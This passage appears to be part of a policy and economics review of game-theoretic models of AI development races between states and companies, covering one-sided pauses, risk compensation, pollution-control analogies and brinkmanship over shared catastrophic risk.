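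If the later model is right, other countries might reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both approaches and think reducing enmity may be better. Their caution seems right, because helping a follower that had no hope of winning could lead it to gamble.

### When fear of catastrophe stops the race

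In both models above, a disaster is at least as bad as losing, yet rivals still risk one to win. If a disaster is bad enough, a state might prefer not to race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that, if the beliefs of people who want the United States to race are right, even a state that wins might not survive the race intact. A superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent and arrived too suddenly for the rival to keep up. But a nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the data centres first. Developers are also most likely to lose control of a system during a sudden leap in capability. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government.

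Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. They conclude that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends heavily on treating holding back alone as only slightly worse than a two-way race. If states regard being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction, as Katzke and Futerman themselves assume, they need much more confidence in each other (80 per cent in the earlier stag hunt). There is still a case for mutual restraint under that assumption, but not for relying on weak checks.

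Roussel and colleagues vary how bad a catastrophe would be and find four situations, which they call strategic worlds. In "preemption" both states race, and in "safe harmony" both pause. In "trust" each pauses if it expects the other to. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races.

The earlier thresholds were for two equal states. The table keeps the same assumptions, including a 15 per cent risk from racing, and adds a case in which one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. The first column shows how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is.

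| Badness of a catastrophe | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe harmony |
| 10 | Safe harmony | Safe harmony |

A large lead makes a pause easier for the leader, which would still win 62 per cent of the time if it paused while the follower raced. The follower has more to gain from racing, and races unless a catastrophe would be more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above that ratio, both states pause without needing to trust each other, whereas two equal states need a ratio of about 8.9. If the leader pauses but the follower races, an outcome called subversion, the total risk is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

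The 15 per cent is an assumption, and estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan's model of companies uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, with 25 per cent as a cautious lower figure. Gan also notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

Setting the risk at 25 per cent in Roussel and colleagues' formulas makes equal states match a rival's pause more readily (at a ratio of 0.8 rather than 1.6), but a state will pause alone only at a ratio of about 15.8. This is because the model equates safety skipped with speed gained, so a more dangerous racer is also a faster one. If the extra danger came from the technology itself and gave the racer no extra speed, pausing alone would become more attractive.

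### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two states are close to being able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gains V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is not safe, both states lose D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

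- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

When I = 1, π = 80 per cent and D = 100, each state prefers to deploy before its rival once V passes 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 26.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 251 while the lower stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the range in which states deploy at an expected loss, and does not slow the race.

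The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike can expect to survive. But a state inside the suicide region might also survive by waiting, if its rival waits too. If V = 10 and D = 100, deploying first is worth −13, letting the rival deploy is worth −20, and both states get 0 if neither deploys. A state that is sure what its rival will do does best to do the same, so this is a stag hunt again. With these numbers, a state should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 65 per cent.

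On this reading, Tan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about what each state should expect of the other. Tan replies that more hopeful models describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. That is a fair description of a race's final stage, when a rival is known to be ready, but it is less convincing for the years before. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race while the rival is still far from being able to deploy. Near the end, the same monitoring could show a follower that it is about to lose and prompt it to gamble on deploying an unsafe system.

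Tan also infers that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This inference holds only if each state remains as sure as before that the other will deploy. If the disaster made both states hesitate, and each could see the other hesitating, waiting could become the better choice for both.

Different beliefs about safety can make the race worse. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Letting the rival deploy is now worth −30, so the state should wait only if it thinks the chance of the rival deploying is below 43 per cent, rather than 65. The catastrophe no longer cancels out of the decision, so a larger D gives the state more reason to hurry. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and sees it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each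 of whom has justified competing by the danger of leaving AI to others. If a state thought its rival was more careful, a worse catastrophe would instead give it more reason to wait.

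## Models of one-sided restraint: whether the rival slows down or speeds up

Economic research on why one country might offset another's restraint began with pollution control, where countries share the harm but are not in a race.

### A country that cuts its emissions alone

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, considered two countries that each benefit from the total cut in emissions but pay only for their own cuts. Each country cuts emissions until cutting another tonne would cost it more than it would gain. If one country cuts further, the air becomes cleaner, so the other gains less from each additional tonne it cuts and therefore cuts less.

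Suppose that cutting one more tonne of emissions is worth 12 minus the two countries' combined cut to each country, and costs the country making it an amount equal to the tonnes it has already cut. In equilibrium, countries A and B each cut 4 tonnes, because the next tonne is then worth 4 and costs 4. If A commits to cutting 7 tonnes, B's best response is to reduce its own cut to 2.5. This offsets half of A's extra 3 tonnes, so the total rises from 8 to 9.5.

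Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model in a general form. B offsets a share b/(b + c) of A's extra cut by cutting less itself. Here b is how quickly the benefit of cutting another tonne falls as the total cut grows, and c is how quickly B's cost of cutting another tonne rises as B cuts more. As long as each additional tonne costs B more than the last, B offsets less than all of A's extra cut, and total emissions fall. If every tonne cost the same, c would be zero and B would offset the entire cut, as the countries in the contribution game did with an outside donor's gift. B would not react if every tonne did the same damage, because b would then be zero.

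According to Brandt, Hoel also found that a one-sided cut can, in the worst case, raise total emissions, and doubted that environmental groups were wise to press their own governments to act alone. B's reaction in the example can't raise the total alone, because it offsets only part of the cut, but other reactions can add to it. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, separate the free-riding effect from two others that work through trade: carbon leakage, in which polluting production moves to countries that have not cut, and the effect of changed incomes on how much a country will pay for cleaner air.

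Brandt adds a reason for acting alone. If countries face similar costs and one of them has privately learned that cutting is cheap, it can credibly tell the others by making a large cut, and they may then cut more themselves. But the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response from the others, so it will probably be disappointed. The same reasoning could apply to AI. A company that paused at great cost to itself would give evidence that its systems were more dangerous than outsiders had thought, and that evidence might slow its rivals even if the pause alone did not.

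### What a pause changes for an AI rival

In Hoel's model, B pollutes more because A's cut has made B's pollution less harmful. The AI equivalent would be a rival that takes more risk because the leader's pause has made the world safer. This effect is weak in the usual race models because of how catastrophe risks combine.

Suppose a rival could race harder by adding a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leader's systems already carry a 20 per cent risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 80 per cent to 72. If the leader has paused and its systems carry no risk, the chance falls from 100 per cent to 90. Either way, the rival loses a tenth of its expected payoff. The gains from racing also have value only if there is no catastrophe, so the leader's risk shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion and doesn't change the rival's decision.

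The rival's response would change if its government tolerated a fixed amount of total risk. A government that accepted a total risk of 20 per cent, for example, would treat the leader's pause as room to take more risk itself.

The leader's pause also changes the rival's odds of winning. The rival's speed depends on how much going slightly faster would improve those odds, and the improvement is largest when the race is close. A pause therefore gives a distant follower a reason to speed up, because it narrows the gap. A rival that was level before the pause pulls ahead and has less reason to speed up. Any rival that becomes more likely to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe.

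Followers learn from leaders, for instance by reading their papers or studying their products. Once the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from and slows down, even if it tries as hard as before.

### Gan's takeoff model

Gan's models of companies and of countries assign numbers to the odds of winning and to learning from the leader. Both come from working papers dated November 2026 and describe the same takeoff period, which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

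Each developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months whatever it does, between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Stronger AI speeds up research, so the same computing power achieves ten times as much at the end of the period as at the start. A developer at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research. It covers the full distance in 18 months, taking about 15 for the first half and only 3 for the second.

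Safety knowledge reduces the danger of both using existing systems and training stronger ones. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the distance, which a racing developer covers in those last 3 months. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to build up before that second half, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems already in use.

A developer that cuts capability research from 50 to 25 per cent of its computing power finishes only about 4 months later, because it reaches each stage with more computing power than a faster developer would have had at the same stage.

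Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumes many of the other values or adjusts them until the model reproduces that example. The model is therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting the risk under any of them.

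### Three companies, one of which holds back

In the companies paper, each of three companies chooses how much computing power to put into capability research and keeps to that choice. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them own. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a stake, B, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A company that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning the prize.

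Gan sets the strength of this reward for speed so that racing companies choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. That share is therefore an assumption, but the model shows how far it is from the companies' joint interest. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percentage points of cumulative risk (the monthly risks added together). Under the common rule that would serve the three companies best, they would accept a month's delay for 0.25 points. Most of the difference arises because each company can win the prize from the others, but the three together cannot enlarge it by hurrying.

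#### When rivals slow down

Let p be a company's chance of winning the prize. Its incentive to speed up for the sake of the prize is proportional to

Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp)

The p(1 − p) in the numerator is largest when p is one half, because speed makes the most difference in a close race. The denominator is what the company expects to own if there is no catastrophe, and therefore what it would lose if there were one.

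When another company slows down, p rises. If the fraction then falls, the company slows down too, and if the fraction rises, it speeds up. Differentiating shows that the fraction falls when

Π/B > (1 − 2p)/p²

For N equal companies, p is 1/N, and the condition becomes Π/B > N(N − 2). With three companies, the prize must be more than 3 times the stake for rivals to slow down, and with four, more than 8 times. With two, the right-hand side is zero, so any prize is enough. Two equal companies are already in the closest possible race, so if one slows down, the race can only become less close.

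This result is encouraging for a one-sided slowdown in a two-way race, but it applies only when the two companies are level. In Gan's example, the prize is worth 3 times the stake, so under the condition a rival slows down if its chance of winning is above one third and speeds up if it is below. With two companies and Gan's other numbers, a company about nine months behind has a one-third chance of winning. Offsetting should therefore be most common among rivals that are well behind but still have a chance.

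The condition describes the response to a small slowdown, and a large one can have the opposite effect. For a follower with a 20 per cent chance of winning, the incentive to hurry grows as the leader slows down, until the follower's chance reaches one third. The incentive then shrinks, and it falls below its starting level once that chance passes 50 per cent. In this case, a modest slowdown by the leader could make the follower speed up, while a near-complete stop would let it slow down.

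#### How much one company achieves

With three equal companies and a prize worth 3 times the stake, Gan's example lies exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown, though they do react to a large one. The table shows what happens when one company cuts its capability research and the other two adjust.

| Research by the company that holds back (% of computing power) | Research by each rival | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three made the same cut |
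|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no restraint) | 50 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 46 | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 44 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06 | 35 | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, one company adopts the pace that would be best for all three jointly, which is almost a complete stop. The other two are then practically in a two-way race. Each has a nearly even chance of winning the prize and more to lose, so each cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50 to 35 per cent.

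The rivals' response is the reverse of offsetting, but it helps only a little. If they had carried on at 50 per cent, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent by Gan's formulas, so their response accounts for about 4 points of the 18-point fall. By nearly stopping, one company achieves 27 per cent of what a common rule would, mainly because the other two companies are still running dangerous programmes.

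#### Racing faster because safety research works better

In Gan's model, companies speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research yields 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept the same pace. But they raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, this speed-up cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain.

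This risk compensation is milder than in Stafford and colleagues' model because Gan's companies can only change their pace, while the states in that model could switch to a far more dangerous version of the technology.

The calibration fails for some plausible values. If full-speed catastrophe is less likely than about 12 per cent, or if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes companies settle on 50 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, below the first limit, but these estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the right number for the model should be higher.

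### A leading country that pauses

The countries paper has one leader and one follower, which starts six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning what the leader already knows. This learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

If the leader stops, this source dries up as the follower approaches, leaving only the follower's own slower research. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. In a simplified version where its own research has a constant speed, catching up takes

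(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

times as long as the lead, where u is the ratio of progress learned from the leader to the follower's own progress when the leader stops. The factor is 2 when u is about 3.9. It is 1 for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, which would draw level in six months.

Gan assumes the 12 months, taking it from the AI Futures Project's example, and works backwards to find how much the follower must be learning from the leader. If a real follower depends less on the leader than this, a paused leader has less time.

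Under Gan's main assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27 per cent if both do. The follower's restraint adds little because most of the benefit comes from the safety research the leader does during its pause. If the leader gave all its computing power to customers for those 12 months, the risk would be 71 per cent, and the follower would overtake. A mutual pause is more useful because it can last longer. A two-year mutual pause would reduce the risk to 7 per cent, whereas a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months.

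In Gan's simulations, the follower races at full speed from the beginning and follows a set path, so it cannot speed up in response to a pause. The 29 per cent figure therefore does not measure whether a rival would offset a pause.

#### What happens after one country finishes

These figures also depend on what happens once the first country reaches the end of the takeoff period. Gan's main assumption is that this ends the danger from both countries, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to neutralise the other's. The alternative is that each country's AI remains dangerous until that country reaches the end itself. The table compares the two assumptions for several policies the leader could adopt while the follower races.

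| The leader's policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research only with older AI models | 87% | 97% |

A one-sided pause looks excellent in the first column and nearly useless in the second, where the follower still has to go through the most dangerous stage and learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. A mutual pause has the same problem, and two years of it would leave a risk of 79 per cent rather than 7 per cent.

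If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the risk after a one-sided pause would be 62 per cent rather than 94. If it kept learning more slowly but adopted half of the leader's safety findings, the risk would be 47 per cent. A leader that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety findings, unless it is sure that finishing first will end the danger.

#### Why some domestic rules raise the global risk

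The last two rows of the table describe rules that would make the leader's own AI safer. One is a monthly ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the leader's risk below a fixed level. The other delays the use of each new model in research by a set number of months. With no rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the delay would lower it to 68 per cent.

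Both rules slow the leader late in development, so the two countries run very dangerous systems at the same time while neither finishes. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 points to 47. Spreading the delay evenly over the whole period, as the 5 per cent policy in the table does, avoids much of this.

Going very slowly throughout is not a solution either. If the leader devotes the usual 5 per cent of its computing power to safety and keeps capability research at a constant level, the best level in Gan's calculation is 2.5 per cent of computing power, which gives a risk of 57 per cent. At 0.85 per cent, just enough to stay ahead, the risk is 72 per cent, because the follower spends longer at high capability before the leader finishes. At 0.06 per cent, the level that was best for the three companies, a foreign follower would overtake the leader after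 about 14 months.

The warning that domestic rules can increase the risk holds only if the leader's victory ends the danger. In the second column, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99 per cent and the delay lowers it slightly.

### Slowing down to start a truce

In Gan's companies paper, each company picks one pace for the whole period, so it can't slow down for a while to see whether its rivals follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows this in a model of two companies that can change speed at any moment.

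Safety advances at a steady rate that the companies don't control, and more slowly than a racing company can increase its capability. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows or stays the same as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

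Whether the companies race or keep to the safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. As an invented example, suppose that a year of racing raises a company's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing company does.

- If both companies race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster. When racing carries a yearly risk of disaster below 5 per cent, they prefer the race, and no equilibrium of the main kind the paper studies keeps them at the safe pace.
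- If a company's rival is certain to race, the company gives up about 10 points of growth a year by keeping to the safe pace. When the yearly risk is above 10 per cent, it is better off slowing down even so, at least for a while. Constant racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but keeping to the safe pace is.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and the safe pace are equilibria, and the companies would be better off with the safe pace.

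In the middle range, the same slowdown can succeed or fail. In one of the paper's examples, converted to these yearly rates, the risk is equivalent to 9 per cent a year and the leader is one year of racing ahead. The leader slows to the safe pace, and the follower races until it catches up two years later. If both companies then keep to the safe pace, the slowdown is worth about 3.7 years of the leader's current profit. If the follower keeps racing and the leader joins it, the slowdown is worth 3.40 years, slightly less than the 3.45 from racing all along.

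The follower goes at full speed for the first two years in both versions. An observer who saw it racing after the leader had slowed might conclude that it was exploiting the leader's restraint, although in one version it is about to join a truce. It would be better to compare the follower's speed before and after the slowdown, and in this example it was already racing before.

A leader does better to keep racing than to pause if capabilities are already far ahead of safety. In that case, a pause would leave the companies exposed to the risks of existing systems for a long time and give up a lot of growth.

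Secrecy also makes the safe pace harder to maintain. In another version of the model, companies see each other's systems only at deployment, some time after development. A company that cheats can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, the safe pace can survive only if this delay is short enough. When racing is so dangerous that a company would hold back even if its rival always raced, the safe pace survives any delay.

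### Committing to caution

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. As the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

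The three authors find that a company can sometimes gain by committing itself to caution. If the commitment is convincing, competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all the companies can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. A government could encourage private companies to be more careful in the same way, by funding a deliberately cautious project.

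A company cannot easily make a convincing pledge to slow down. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to adopt the jointly best pace would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Rivals that expect a company to abandon its pledge have no reason to slow down in response.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of competitors, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As in Tan's "suicide region", a company that held back would still suffer from a competitor's catastrophe, but here the number of competitors causes the race. With more companies, one company's caution also removes a smaller part of the danger.

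### Why the models disagree

In Hoel's model, countries offset each other's pollution cuts, while the companies in Gan's main example and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model slow down together. The main difference is that Hoel's countries are not competing for a prize. They respond only to the damage from pollution, and each tonne does more damage the more pollution there already is. In the AI models, a catastrophe destroys everything, including the prize, and the rival's response depends mostly on its prospects in the race.

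Those prospects differ between rivals, which explains some of the disagreement among models of AI competition. Gan's three companies start level and slow down when a rival holds back, but his formula implies that a distant follower would speed up. The follower in Roussel and colleagues' model may also race while the leader pauses, but it would have raced anyway, so only Gan's distant follower offsets the leader's restraint.

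The models also differ on whether two racers create more danger than their separate risks combined. In the game of chicken they do, because each makes the other careless, and this gives a racer a strong reason to offset a rival's pause. Gan's companies paper leaves this effect out, since each company's risk depends only on its own pace. If real developers make each other careless, his results understate the incentive to offset a pause.

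Safety research has opposite effects in different models for a similar reason. In Gan's model, companies race faster when safety research becomes more productive, because less danger remains for delay to remove. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress on safety makes companies more willing to hold back, because the safe pace becomes faster and they give up less growth by keeping to it. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether AI development is safe at some pace or only less dangerous when it is slower.

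## Models in which a country gains by raising the shared risk

In the models so far, a country that adds to the shared risk would prefer that the danger didn't exist. A careless country wants to save money or time. A country that offsets a rival's restraint and a follower that gambles on a technology it barely understands both want to win. A country that raises the risk deliberately benefits from the danger, but only because of how its rival reacts.

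The rival might respond by paying for the safety work that the country has neglected, by offering the country better terms in a negotiation, or by slowing down out of fear. Climate economists have modelled the first two responses, and the idea of frightening a rival comes from nuclear strategy. The case for expecting any of these responses with AI therefore rests largely on analogy.

### Leaving another country to pay

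In the contribution game, each of two equally worried countries would like to announce that it will pay nothing for safety research. The other has little reason to believe this, because either country would pay for all 69 units itself if the other paid nothing.

Konrad (1992), in *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, described how a country could make such a refusal believable in the case of pollution. The country adopts a technology that makes emissions expensive to cut, even though one that makes cuts cheaper is available at no extra cost. Other countries then expect it to cut little, so they cut more themselves. Buchholz and Konrad (1994) published a version as a journal article under the same title.

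A country can gain in the same way in the contribution game. Suppose country A closes its safety institutes and trains no researchers, so that a unit of research costs it 2 instead of 1. A would then fund research only up to 35 units, which leaves the risk at 10 per cent. B still wants the risk down to 5 per cent, which takes 69 units, so B pays for all of them and A pays nothing. The table gives each country's spending plus expected loss, with A's first, so lower numbers are better. It assumes that equally capable countries split the cost.

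| | B stays good at research | B becomes bad at research |
|---|---|---|
| A stays good at research | 85, 85 | 119, 50 |
| A becomes bad at research | 50, 119 | 135, 135 |

This is a game of chicken in which each country wants the other to stay good at research. If B stays good at it, A saves 35 by becoming bad at it. The risk stays at 5 per cent, and the only change is in who pays. If both become bad at it, the risk doubles to 10 per cent and each ends up with a cost of 135.

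The tactic doesn't always benefit the country that uses it. In Hoel's pollution example, countries A and B each cut 4 tonnes. If A's costs of cutting pollution doubled, A would cut 2.4 tonnes and B would cut 4.8, so B would make up only half of A's reduction in cuts. A would end up slightly worse off, with a net benefit of 54.7 instead of 56, because its remaining cuts would cost more.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) finds a similar motive when countries first invest in renewable energy and then choose their emissions. A country that has built fewer windmills will burn more fuel later, and the other countries then burn less, for the same reason as in Hoel's model. Every country therefore builds fewer windmills than it would if the others could not respond, and all end up with more pollution and lower payoffs.

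This mechanism, like Hoel's, applies poorly to AI, because in the usual race models one country's risk hardly changes what its rival gains by being careful. The version in the table is more plausible because it requires only that safety research protect both countries. It fails if each country's research protects only its own systems, because B can't make up for A's neglect by doing more research at home. B could still offer to pay for safety work in A, but then the two would be bargaining over the danger that A poses.

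### Raising the danger before a negotiation

Countries in a negotiation compare any agreement with what they would get if the talks failed. In the standard model of bargaining, A ends up with

F_A + α(T − F_A − F_B)

where F_A and F_B are what the two countries get without an agreement, T is what they get in total with one, and α is A's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Making B's fallback worse by 1 gains A α, and making its own fallback worse by 1 costs A 1 − α.

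Suppose that A would lose 500 and B 1,000 in a catastrophe, that the risk without an agreement is 5 per cent, and that an agreement would remove it. With equal bargaining power, B pays A 12.5 for the agreement. If A first raises the no-agreement risk to 10 per cent, the payment doubles to 25. An agreement would remove the extra risk too, but if the talks fail, A's expected loss is 50 instead of 25, so the tactic is worthwhile only if A thinks the chance of failure is below one in three. Chemical plants had a similar reason to keep producing the waste gas HFC-23 once they could earn credits for destroying it.

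A profits in this example only because it has less to lose than B. If each would lose 1,000, they would make the agreement at either level of risk without payment.

Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, show that the tactic can also benefit the side that uses it when the two sides suffer equally. Two regions set their policies now and negotiate over emissions later. A region can make its later emissions hard to cut, for instance by putting off investment in clean equipment, and it will then pollute more if the talks fail. Both regions bear part of the damage, but only the first saves on investment and keeps the profits of its polluting industry, so a little more pollution leaves it almost no worse off overall.

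Beccherle and Tirole call this pressure on the other region a brinkmanship effect. The effect is stronger when the other region suffers more from pollution and when the first region has more bargaining power. A region with little bargaining power also invests less, but for a different reason. It expects a deal to leave it barely better off than if the talks failed, so it prepares for failure. Without a deal, it would pollute heavily and have less use for clean equipment.

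Emissions after the agreement therefore end up higher than if the regions had agreed at the start. In one version of the model, each region can sell firms permits in advance for pollution in the later period. When demand for permits is linear and the regions value their firms' profits, they sell so many that emissions after the agreement are the same as they would have been without any talks. In some other cases, emissions are even higher. Beccherle and Tirole conclude that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty should at least agree to limit advance sales.

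The brinkmanship effect is likely to fade as the number of regions grows, because a small region has little bargaining power. It would not fade for this reason in AI talks between two leading countries.

Harstad describes the same problem for countries that prepared well. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a lower emissions limit. He quotes a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already used more renewable energy. Countries that foresee this pressure invest less before the talks than they would if no talks were coming.

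As a result, a short-term agreement can leave every country worse off than no agreement, especially when there are many countries, investment is expensive and the equipment lasts a long time. But once the investments are in place, every country gains from negotiating, so they cannot easily promise not to negotiate. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) finds that a short agreement should set tougher limits than a long one, to encourage investment. Part of the fall in investment is not strategic, since countries that expect a treaty to reduce the damage see less need for windmills.

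A government might put off AI safety research, or build as many data centres as it could, before talks on limiting AI development. If its systems were already safe, it would lose little by accepting strict safety rules, and others would expect it to accept them. It has this motive only while it expects serious talks. The motive is also easy to confuse with preparing for a race in case the talks fail, because the two would look much the same from outside.

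### Frightening a rival into holding back

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how one nuclear power could pressure another when neither could credibly threaten to start a war on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a "threat that leaves something to chance". A country takes a step that might lead to war whether or not it wants one, such as sending forces into a crisis where one frightened officer could start the shooting. The danger lasts until one side backs down, and the side that minds the danger more has more reason to back down first. A country could try this with AI by training a very powerful system without adequate safeguards and letting its rival know.

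Suppose that this recklessness adds r to the probability of catastrophe and that the rival responds with restraint that removes s. If a catastrophe would cost the reckless country L, and the rival's restraint is worth G to it in the race, then recklessness pays when

G > (r − s)L

In an invented example, a country's recklessness adds two percentage points of risk, its rival's restraint removes one, and L is 1,000. The net rise of one point raises the country's expected loss by 10, so the country gains only if it values the rival's restraint at more than 10. If the rival holds back only half the time and otherwise carries on as before, the country must value that restraint at more than 30.

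Skipping safety work may also save the country money or time. If it saves more than 20, the saving outweighs the harm from the two added points of risk, and the country would skip the work whatever its rival did, out of ordinary carelessness. If it saves only 5, the country skips the work only because it expects its rival to respond by holding back, and it gains if that restraint is worth more than 5.

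#### What the rival stands to lose

The rival also has to find it worthwhile to give way. If it too would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, removing one percentage point of risk through restraint is worth 10 to it, so it will not give up more than 10 to do so. In a race where one country's gain is the other's loss, the rival gives up G, the same amount the reckless country gains. The tactic then fails, because the reckless country needs G to be above 10 and the rival will give way only if G is below 10.

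It could work if the rival had more to lose. A rival that would lose 2,000 would give up anything worth less than 20, which leaves a range between 10 and 20 where recklessness succeeds. In general, with A as the reckless country and B as the rival, the range exists only if

r < s(1 + L_B/L_A)

When both countries fear the catastrophe equally, a country can gain by being reckless only if this adds less than twice the risk that the rival's restraint removes. This limit is lower when the rival can do less to reduce the danger.

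#### Giving the rival a new reason to stop

Even this overstates the tactic's benefit. If the rival's restraint removes one point of risk whether or not the country is reckless, a rival willing to stop for that one point would already have stopped, and the country's recklessness gives the rival no new reason to do so.

One way around this is for the dangers to compound, as they do in the earlier game of chicken, so that the rival's restraint removes more risk when the first country is reckless than when it is careful. Another way is for the first country to promise to become careful again once the rival slows down. By slowing down, the rival would then remove three points of risk instead of one, which is worth 30 to it, and the first country would bear the extra danger only while it waited.

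A threat of this second kind can work even when both countries are equally afraid, but the rival can make the same threat in return. If the rival refuses to give in, the reckless country is left facing a danger it would rather end, so the rival has a reason to wait for it to back down.

A country can deal with that by making its recklessness hard to reverse. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on threats and conflict involving advanced AI, uses the example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. Both drivers have reason to do this as early as possible, and Clifton calls the result a commitment race. If they do it at the same moment, neither can swerve.

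The two requirements conflict, because the country has to be unable to stop while its rival holds out but able to stop as soon as the rival gives way. Nuclear forces on alert can roughly meet both, because they can stand down. Safety research is harder to use in this way, because a country that has neglected it for a year can't produce the missing knowledge in a week, and no one can recall an AI system that has already escaped.

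### Would it work with AI?

A rival might race harder instead of giving way. Suppose that, in the example with two points of added risk, the rival gives way half the time and speeds up the other half. If speeding up adds one point of risk and sets the reckless country back in the race as much as the rival's restraint would have advanced it, then the expected gain is zero and the expected loss is 20. This is a realistic worry about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026), a paper on the dangers of a contest between the United States and China, cites a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Trying to frighten such officials would give them another reason to hurry.

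The rival could also use force, and Rendall and colleagues consider cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless, but they think either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A country that advertised a dangerous AI project would give its rival evidence that makes an attack more likely, so it would have to count war among the risks of its recklessness.

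The rival may not notice the danger, or may not believe in it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise. Missing safety work is probably even harder to detect. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive war less likely but would also make threats to raise the shared risk useless. Clifton notes that close monitoring might let one country discover the other's dangerous project early, but that it also gives a country more reason to give up its ability to back down, because the other can see it do so.

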